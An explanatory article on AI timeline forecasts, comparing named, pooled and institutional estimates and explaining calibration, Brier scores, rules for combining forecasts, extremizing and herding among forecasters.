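# Named, pooled and institutional forecasts of AI progress and risk

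## Named, pooled and institutional forecasts of AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. The capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. Governments, companies and research funders already use such forecasts to make decisions, though few of the forecasts can be checked against outcomes yet.

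A named forecast identifies the person who made it. An anonymous forecast hides its author from a stated audience. A pseudonymous forecast uses a lasting label, such as a username or a panel number, so that others can track the author's accuracy without learning a real name. A pooled forecast combines many individual forecasts into one number or distribution by a rule, such as taking the median. An institutional estimate is a forecast that people inside an organisation agree on and the organisation issues in its own name. These categories overlap. Most pooled forecasts of AI combine answers from people whose names readers never see, but anyone could average the signed forecasts of ten well-known researchers.

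### Timelines in late 2026

Published timelines differ by decades. Most are medians, meaning the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will have happened by that date.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members sign their forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a median of mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", and Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2030. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best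 human researchers without AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

Much later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Its pooled date for "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was also 2047. That date reflects what researchers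 expected in autumn 2023, not their current views, and AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, falls in between. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a community forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters. Finally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might fail at it completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). OpenAI repeated the date in September 2026.

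| Source | When made | Event, and any condition | Date given | Whom readers can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo |
| Lifland | 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Lifland |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially | Likely in 2027 | The post's authors |
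| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 | Nobody behind a given answer |
| Metaculus community | 26 July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Account names at most |
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence, if science continues without major negative disruption | 2047 | Nobody behind a given answer |
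| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal | Altman, as the speaker |

The table's rows describe different events under different conditions, so they cannot show that people who sign their forecasts expect AI sooner. An Automated Coder has to replace software engineers at one company. The AGI in the LEAP question has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question also asks when a majority of panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears.

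The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 and, if it does, even odds that it happens by 2050. For a forecaster who holds both views, the unconditional probability of the event by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The panel put its conditional 75% point at 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives even odds by roughly 2057. This date is only indicative, since the median 80% and the median 2050 need not come from the same person.

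How a question is asked can produce a wider gap than any in the table. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would outperform humans at all tasks and another when all occupations would become fully automatable. The pooled dates were 2047 and 2116, though the two events are nearly the same and both groups answered the same survey with the same anonymity. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year difference. Phrasing may account for all of it, but only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that science continues undisturbed, and only those asked about occupations had first answered several questions about particular jobs. Within the tasks question, the form of the answer had a smaller effect. Respondents who named the year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a fixed year put them 34 years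 away.

A single forecaster may hold several timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six meanings of the word, including the time until a system with given abilities exists, until it affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only even odds that it will actually do half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to.

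Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone on the same day, both under their own names, and still differed by two years. Mowshowitz, also writing under his own name, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, a week after the AI Futures team had called it likely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often disagree widely. Language models drafted this report for the policy institute RAND, and researchers directed and checked the work, so it is more useful as a survey of the field than as independent evidence.

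### Who knows whose forecast it is

A forecasting project can decide separately whether the organiser, the other forecasters and the readers know who made each forecast. An organiser who knows can follow a person's record, ask for reasons or give more weight to people who have done well. Other forecasters who know may defer to a colleague or deliberately differ from one. If readers know, the forecaster's public reputation is at stake.

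Whether or not forecasters are named, an organiser can publish every individual number or only a summary. A single figure can come from a formula or from participants negotiating until they reach a number they can all accept.

| Source | Who knows whose number it is | Individual numbers | How they become one figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Everyone | Published | They did not in April; in November the authors also gave a shared range |
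| LEAP | The organiser, but not the readers | Summaries by group | Formula (median) |
| Metaculus | Others see an account name, which need not be a real one | Visible mainly where a user chooses to post one | Formula |
| AI Impacts | Neither the readers nor the other respondents | A random sample, plotted without names | Formula (average of the individual distributions) |
| OpenAI | Readers know the speaker, but not whose judgement set the date | None | Company decision |

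The AI Impacts row shows why it helps to separate publishing forecasts from naming forecasters. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of individual forecasts next to the pooled curve, so readers can see how widely researchers differ without learning what any one of them thinks. LEAP panelists are anonymous to the public, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises the panel, can match each person's answers from one round to the next. The institute needed this matching to report how 264 experts and superforecasters had changed their views of AI's impact over nine months.

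The AI Futures forecasters are at the opposite extreme, where everyone can see everyone else's forecasts, and this makes the forecasts less independent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each weighted the available methods for themselves, but Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland's judgement, so their two forecasts are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. Outsiders also use the numbers as reference points. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) initially placed their own view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After rechecking the figures, they decided they were close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and a later milestone, and added that their views were not very stable. Separate forecasts do show disagreement that a negotiated estimate would hide, though one reader of the AI Futures Project's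 blog found it "very odd" that two colleagues should publish divergent forecasts at all, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other.

It is unclear whose beliefs institutional forecasts express. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its term for AI with roughly the intellectual abilities of leading experts across many fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to work out what the prediction means from several company statements before disagreeing with it. Its author puts the probability at 6%. Readers can hold him to that estimate, but they cannot tell how many people at Anthropic would have endorsed the company's date.

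### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

A median forecast gives little information about the rest of the distribution. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so half of his probability lies outside the 18 years from 2027 to 2045. The most likely single year, or mode, can also differ from the median, and it comes earlier when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario of AI development, to correct readers who took the title for their central estimate. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

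Readers can also mistake a model's output for its author's opinion. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland separates the output of the group's models from "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecasters adjust that output for whatever they think the model leaves out.

Forecasts are simplest to score on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. A lower score is better.

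Suppose that three people forecast whether AI systems will pass ten different tests by the end of the year, and the systems pass five.

- Ana says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25.
- Ben says 80% for five tests, of which the systems pass four, and 20% for the other five, of which they pass one. He is calibrated too, but he has told the tests apart, and his score is 0.16.
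- Carl sorts the tests exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. He is wrong twice, each time by the full amount, and scores 0.20.

So the score rewards knowledge that calibration alone does not measure, and it penalizes false certainty. It also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, they should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster's report does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. A person who believes 20% but says 50% to please an audience adds 0.09 to their expected score.

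To score a timeline in this way, an organiser has to turn it into questions such as "Will it happen before 2028?" and wait for them to resolve. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, and anyone can score that in little more than a year. A median of 2050 takes far longer to test. Smaller claims can be tested sooner. In August even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. The group now reads METR's report as implying that this happened. If that is right, the model scores at least 0.92 on that question, close to the worst possible score. One bad miss does not establish poor calibration, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. Sarma and colleagues point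 out that AGI forecasting lacks the many resolved questions needed to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

### What makes one forecast better than another

Judging forecasts by accuracy alone favours easy questions. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even when any particular one is improbable. By that standard, a scenario can be worth writing even if its author expects most of its details to be wrong.

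Honesty is different from accuracy. A forecaster may report a sincere belief that is badly wrong, or move a number towards a respected colleague's and happen to be more accurate. The Brier score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score. Someone who signs a forecast may care more about how it looks now, and someone who answers an anonymous survey may not care much about the score or how the forecast looks.

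A forecast may also be valuable for its reasoning. Lifland and colleagues present several simple extrapolations and a larger model, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, so a reader who rejects one input can see how the result changes. Critics can then challenge the inputs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. A pooled median alone gives readers no reasoning to examine, though organisers can collect written reasons along with the numbers, as the Forecasting Research Institute does.

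These forecasts may not be enough for someone with a decision to make. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend forecasts that state how the outlook shifts under different choices. They also recommend that planners prepare for a range of plausible scenarios rather than for the most likely date. Mowshowitz is much more alarmed but gives similar advice. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that has no fallback if the crucial events come later. Both pieces of advice depend on whether the early dates deserve more than a negligible probability, not on whether the right median is 2027 or 2050. A median alone does not give the probability of those early dates.

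## How individual forecasts are combined

To get a single probability or date from a group, an organiser has to choose a rule for combining the individual answers. Applied to the same answers, different rules can produce medians several years apart, and no rule removes an error that every forecaster makes.

### Why an average can beat its typical member

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of it, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research.

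Arithmetic guarantees part of this improvement. Let *xᵢ* be the individual forecasts, *c* their mean and *θ* the true value. Each person's error is the distance from their forecast to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

*xᵢ* − *θ* = (*xᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone produces a cross term, 2(*c* − *θ*) times the average of (*xᵢ* − *c*). That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

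(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *θ*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *c*)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Unless everyone gives the same forecast, the mean has a smaller squared error than the individual forecasts do on average.

The squared error of a mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three people expect a milestone in 2030, 2034 and 2044, and it happens in 2033. Their errors are 3, 1 and 11 years, so their average squared error is (9 + 1 + 121) ÷ 3, or about 43.7. The variance of their forecasts is about 34.7. Their mean forecast, 2036, is off by three years, and its squared error of 9 is the difference between those two figures. The same relationship holds for probabilities, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, so the Brier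 score of an average probability is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores.

This guarantee concerns the typical member, so the best individual forecast can still beat the mean. The person who said 2034 did, though nobody could have known in advance who would. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that a more varied group is sure to be more accurate only when compared with a group that has the same average error. Recruiting people with wild opinions increases the variance, but it often increases the average error too.

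Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, compare a group's average with the judgement of one member drawn at random, and allow the draw to favour more skilled members. They conclude that some weighted average is almost always preferable to picking a single person, even when the members are biased, unless the organiser can identify the best member with certainty. They also re-analysed a sports-betting experiment whose researchers had deliberately made participants more biased. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but still better than those of its individual members. Similarly, a pooled AGI date could be closer to the truth than the typical respondent's date and still be decades wrong.

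### The limit set by shared errors

Adding people to a group helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each forecaster's error averages zero and has variance *s*², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *n* errors then contains *n* terms of size *s*², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the mean:

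*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same. With *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the error variance is 0.37 for 10 people and 0.307 for 100. The average of *n* independent forecasts would have an error variance of 1/*n*, so the average of 10 people is as accurate as that of 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, independent forecasters. For 100 people the equivalent is about 3.3, and even a survey of thousands could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, which is also about 3.3.

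The formula leaves out any bias that the whole group shares. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gives a more general version that includes the square of the group's average bias as a separate term, which adding more people does not reduce.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the resulting upper limits on precision and value "remarkably low". The assumption that every pair of forecasts has the same correlation is a simplification, but *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that it fits the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of economists, nearly perfectly for both growth and inflation. The paper tested the assumption by measuring how accuracy improves as more forecasts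 are averaged.

Economists' forecasting errors become known within months or years, so researchers can estimate how strongly they correlate. They cannot yet do this for forecasts of AGI dates. They also cannot infer the correlation from the spread of the forecasts, because a shared error moves all the forecasts together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If each forecast has error variance *s*² and the errors have pairwise correlation *r*, the expected variance among the forecasts in a large group is close to (1 − *r*)*s*². This is 0.7 both when *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3 and when *s*² = 7 and *r* = 0.9, but the error variance of the mean forecast is about 0.3 in the first case and 6.3 in the second.

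AI forecasters' errors are probably highly correlated, because many forecasters study the same benchmarks, read the same essays and know each other. If METR's tasks overstate how well AI systems do real work, everyone who extrapolates from those tasks will tend to give dates that are too early. The wording of a question can also skew every respondent's answer in the same direction, and averaging the forecasts cannot remove an error they all share.

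Forecasts also appear to vary with forecasters' social circles. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018 and found that the conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected earlier dates and were less uncertain. They may have picked up these beliefs from each other or chosen the conference because they already held them. Either way, a survey that recruits mostly from one such conference will get less independent information than its number of respondents suggests.

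Copying can make a group's combined forecast less accurate even when each person benefits from it. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated people who predict an outcome from a few of its many causes. Some learned alone, while others could copy whoever was doing better. Copying reduced the accuracy of the group's majority vote because people came to rely on the same causes. The most accurate groups contained the least accurate individuals. The result doesn't show that isolation is best overall, because real forecasters also exchange arguments and correct each other's mistakes.

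An organiser may therefore do better to recruit different kinds of people than more people. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows that the most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority of a small group, while the type whose members share the least error should form the majority of a large one. Suppose that AI researchers have an individual error variance of *s*² = 1 and an error correlation of *r* = 0.3, and that a more mixed set of people has *s*² = 2 and *r* = 0.05. With three people, the error variance of the mean is 0.53 for the researchers and 0.73 for the mixed group. With 100 people, it is 0.31 for the researchers and 0.12 for the mixed group, so the mixed group is more accurate even though each of its members is a worse forecaster than each researcher.

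### Rules for combining probabilities

Suppose that one person gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gives 5%.

The **median** is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of answers is even. In a large group, a single extreme answer barely moves it, whether that answer is careless or well informed. The median therefore suits a survey whose organiser distrusts some of the extreme answers. Unlike the mean, it can score worse than the group's members do on average. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, the median scores 0.81, while the members' average score is 0.54. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have reached little consensus on whether means or medians are more accurate in practice.

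The **linear pool** is the ordinary average of the probabilities, here 32.5%. It makes most sense when the organiser thinks one forecaster understands the situation correctly but cannot tell which. If each forecaster is equally likely to be the one who does, the probability of the event is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5%, which is the linear pool.

The **geometric mean of odds** converts each forecast to odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. It then multiplies the odds from *n* people and takes the *n*th root, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For forecasts of 60% and 5%, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.053. The square root of their product is 0.281, and converting back gives 0.281 ÷ 1.281, or about 22%. This method makes sense when forecasters are as likely to overstate the odds by some factor as to understate them by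 the same factor.

The geometric mean also responds consistently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters agree that a new result doubles the odds of AGI by 2035. Their forecasts rise to 75% and about 9.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds also doubles, from 0.281 to 0.562. The linear pool rises to 42%, but doubling the odds of the original 32.5% pool gives 49%. The linear pool's result therefore depends on whether the organiser combines the forecasts before or after the evidence is taken into account.

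The two rules differ most when somebody gives a very low or very high probability:

| Two forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| 20% and 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 20% and 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 60% and 0% | 30% | 0% |

Changing the second person's forecast from 1% to 0.01% barely affects the linear pool but lowers the geometric mean by a factor of nearly ten. This sensitivity is useful if the person has strong evidence for the smaller number, but many people cannot tell such small probabilities apart. A single forecast of exactly 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts, so organisers who use it must decide how to treat such answers.

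Wang and colleagues find that simple averages often beat more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts, partly because estimating unequal weights introduces errors. In principle, an organiser could still improve on a simple average by weighting people unequally, for instance according to their past accuracy. The weights that minimise expected squared error depend on how large each person's errors are and how they correlate with everyone else's. Most of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from statistical forecasts of series with long records, where these weights should be easier to estimate than for AGI forecasts.

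### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. In terms of the probability *p*, the new value is

*pᵃ* ÷ [*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*]

With *a* = 2.5, a pool of 70% becomes about 89%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons to move combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median, and arguably does not affect the geometric mean of odds. The second reason applies to the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. Forecasters who know that they lack some of the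 evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, but if different people have different parts of the evidence, the group as a whole can justifiably be more confident than any of its members.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the second reason with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Somebody picks one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they watched different flips, it is 4/5, because the second head doubles the odds from 2 to 4. An exponent of 2 gives 4/5, whereas the linear pool and the geometric mean both stay at 2/3. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies.

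*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that a pooled forecast should move away from the prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone has seen specific evidence. The prior is 50% in the coin example but can differ elsewhere. Suppose instead that one coin in ten has two heads. If two forecasters each see a separate flip land heads, each should say 18%, and the two flips together justify 31%. Squaring the pooled odds would move the forecast in the wrong direction, to 5%.

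Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasts of international politics. Baron and colleagues analysed a tournament in which 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For people who rated themselves as less expert, the best exponent for the mean was 3.08, which improved the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For self-rated experts, the best exponent was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. The best exponents for the medians were smaller, at 2.34 for the less expert group and 1.78 for the experts, as expected if the ends of the scale distort only the means.

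These improvements probably overstate what an organiser could have achieved at the time. The researchers chose each exponent to give the best score on the same questions they used to report the results. They also left out a question they considered misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing worsens scores most on such questions. In later work they found that the best exponent was sometimes below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

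Satopää, Baron and colleagues developed a similar rule with a single adjustable parameter in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). The rule outperformed several widely used rules at combining forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* argues that analysts could fit the parameter too closely to past questions.

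Extremizing is harder to justify for AI timelines. The coin example suggests extremizing strongly only if forecasters have separate evidence, and AI forecasters mostly study the same public results. There is also no agreed prior probability of AGI by a given year, so an organiser cannot be sure whether to raise or lower the pooled forecast. Mistakes could be large, since an exponent of 2.5 turns a pooled 5% into about 0.06%. For short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by December, an organiser could at least choose an exponent using one set of resolved questions and test it on another.

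A similar argument applies to forecasts of quantities. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends moving an average away from the value that someone with no specific information would give. For the arrival of AGI, people disagree about that value too.

### Combining dates

Timelines raise a further problem, because an organiser can average either the probabilities for a given date or the dates for a given probability. Suppose forecaster A gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2029 and 90% by 2035, while forecaster B gives 10% by 2029, 20% by 2035 and 50% by 2050.

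| | A | B | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| By 2035 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| By 2050 | At least 90% | 50% | At least 70% |

A's median is 2029 and B's is 2050, so the average of the medians is mid-2039. The average probability rises from 30% in 2029 to 55% in 2035, and on a straight line between those points it reaches 50% after 4.8 years, close to 2034. By mid-2039 it is at least 59%. The two methods give dates more than five years apart because averaging the medians ignores how quickly each probability rises. A's probability rises four times as fast as B's between 2029 and 2035, so A largely determines when the average probability passes 50%.

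*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls the averaging of probabilities "vertical" and the averaging of dates "horizontal", after the direction of averaging on a graph of cumulative probability. The two methods can produce very different shapes even when their medians agree. For example, if two forecasters give bell curves centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of four years, both methods give a median of 2040. Vertical averaging produces a curve with a peak near each forecaster's date and a standard deviation of nearly 11 years. Horizontal averaging produces a single bell curve centred on 2040, still with a standard deviation of four years, so its most likely year is one that both forecasters consider improbable. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that, in general, the two methods give the same mean, but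 horizontal averaging never gives a larger variance than vertical averaging.

Whether to average forecasters' probabilities or their dates depends on why they disagree. If one forecaster thinks present methods will lead to AGI and another thinks they won't, the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between their dates, and averaging the probabilities preserves both possibilities. Averaging the dates makes more sense if the forecasters agree about how AGI will arrive and each has misjudged the date by a random amount. Disagreements over whether benchmarks reflect real work seem closer to the first case, which favours averaging the probabilities.

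Surveys of AI researchers have used several methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, either with many systems together ("narrow") or with one system ("broad"). They reported the median and mean answers, and also fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves by a median rule. The results in years from 2018 to even odds were as follows:

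| Tasks AI could do | Median answer | Mean answer | Median of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 90%, narrow | 25 | 65 | 25 |
| 90%, broad | 32.5 | 61 | 33 |
| 99%, narrow | 50 | 78 | 50 |
| 99%, broad | 50 | 106 | 56 |

A few very distant answers can explain the high means. The researchers kept answers of up to 5,000 years, and one answer of 4,000 years among 160 people adds 25 years to a mean. The means also put a single "broad" system that can do 90% of tasks earlier than "narrow" systems that can do 90% of them together. This cannot be right, since the single system would also meet the "narrow" definition.

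Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared methods of combining forecasts using a 2019 survey of AI researchers. They fitted a gamma curve, a flexible shape with two parameters, to each of 289 people's answers. They then took the median of each parameter separately, which gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Averaging everyone's probabilities for each year gave nearly the same median but a flatter curve. The flatter curve implies a higher chance of early arrival, so the choice of method matters to anyone planning for early dates, even though it barely changes the median.

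### "Never" and conditional forecasts

Some people think that AGI may never arrive, but an average of dates cannot include that answer because "never" is not a number. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated answers above 5,000 years as "never" and left them out of the numerical results. Of 164 people, 15 gave such an answer for at least one scenario, and all 15 gave it for both of the 99% scenarios. Leaving out such people makes a pool look more confident than the full group surveyed. If a linear pool included all 164 people and these 15 gave 0% for every date, the other 149 would have to average 55% for the pool to reach 50%.

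Fitting a curve to someone's answers can also build in the assumption that an event will eventually happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, even if the person who gave the answers thinks machines may never match humans. They suspect this is partly why their pooled curve was so steep, and they advise caution about its forecasts for distant dates.

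The rules differ widely in how they treat "never". Suppose that C, who is certain that AGI will never arrive, joins A and B. The linear pool then reaches 50% only when A's and B's probabilities add up to 150%. B does not reach 50% until 2050, so the pooled median moves from about 2034 to 2050 or later. It is 2050 only if A is certain that AGI will have arrived by then. The middle of the three medians is 2050, because "never" counts as the latest answer. C alone determines the geometric mean of odds, which is zero for every year.

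Organisers can avoid open-ended dates by asking, as LEAP does, when AGI will arrive assuming it arrives before 2100. The drawback is that pooling the answers gives people who think AGI unlikely as much influence on the conditional date as people who think it nearly certain. Suppose Dana gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, an 80% chance that it arrives by 2050. Emil gives 30% and 20%. Their conditional answers for 2050 average 50%.

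Dana's unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 72% and Emil's is 6%, which average 39%. Their probabilities of AGI before 2100 average 60%. Dividing 39% by 60% gives a conditional probability of 65%, rather than the 50% obtained by averaging their conditional probabilities. This method gives Dana's conditional probability more weight, as it should, because she contributes most of the probability that AGI arrives this century. A reader who had only the two averages would multiply 60% by 50% and get a 30% chance of AGI by 2050, which is nine points too low. An organiser who has both answers from each person can avoid this mistake by multiplying each person's answers together before pooling.

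## How attribution changes what forecasters say

Forecasters whose names are attached to their forecasts may have reasons to report something other than what they believe, but every rule for combining forecasts treats the answers as sincere. Forecasters may herd, which means reporting a forecast closer to other people's than their own belief is, or exaggerate, which means reporting one further away in order to stand out.

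Neither word applies to someone who changes their mind and moves towards a colleague's forecast because they think the colleague probably knows something. Laster, Bennett and Geoum note in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that this kind of adjustment should improve the person's accuracy, while copying the consensus merely to look well informed should reduce it. A reader who sees only the published numbers cannot easily tell which has happened.

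Most of the research concerns professional economists who forecast growth, inflation and interest rates. The outcomes are known within months or a few years, so researchers can check whether the forecasters' errors follow a pattern.

### Why reputation can lead to herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) offered an influential model of herding, which Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) describe in their review, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each cares only about how able their employer thinks they are. Able managers tend to receive similar information, so if the second manager contradicts the first, the employer has reason to suspect that at least one of them lacks ability. The second manager therefore copies the first and ignores their own information, so the employer learns nothing from the second decision.

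A forecaster can have a motive to herd even when there are no other forecasters to copy. Suppose public information suggests that an AI system will score 60% on a test in December, while a forecaster's own analysis suggests 80%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 70%. Readers who assume she is honest can infer from this that her analysis pointed to 80%. But she expects the result to be 70%, so she expects readers to conclude in December that her analysis was ten points too high. She would look more expert if they thought her analysis had pointed to 70%. To give that impression, she would have to report 65%, halfway between 60% and 70%.

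Readers who understand that a forecaster wants to look accurate will stop taking her number at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster who cares only about her reputation can then credibly convey whether her information lies above or below the public expectation, but not by how much. A strong desire to look accurate can therefore make her forecast less useful.

Reputation can also push forecasts away from the public expectation. The argument above depends on the forecaster not knowing how good her own information is. If she does know, a forecast far from the public expectation can signal confidence, because only someone with precise information would sensibly move that far. According to Marinovic and colleagues, this effect is stronger when the public information is already precise.

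### Why competition can lead to exaggeration

Publications that survey economists often celebrate the most accurate forecaster. Laster and colleagues report that *Business Week* ran an article about the economist with the closest forecast for the previous year, along with a photograph, and that the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* honoured its winner at an annual dinner. Journalists had little reason to single out the worst forecaster, since the surveys depended on firms' willingness to take part.

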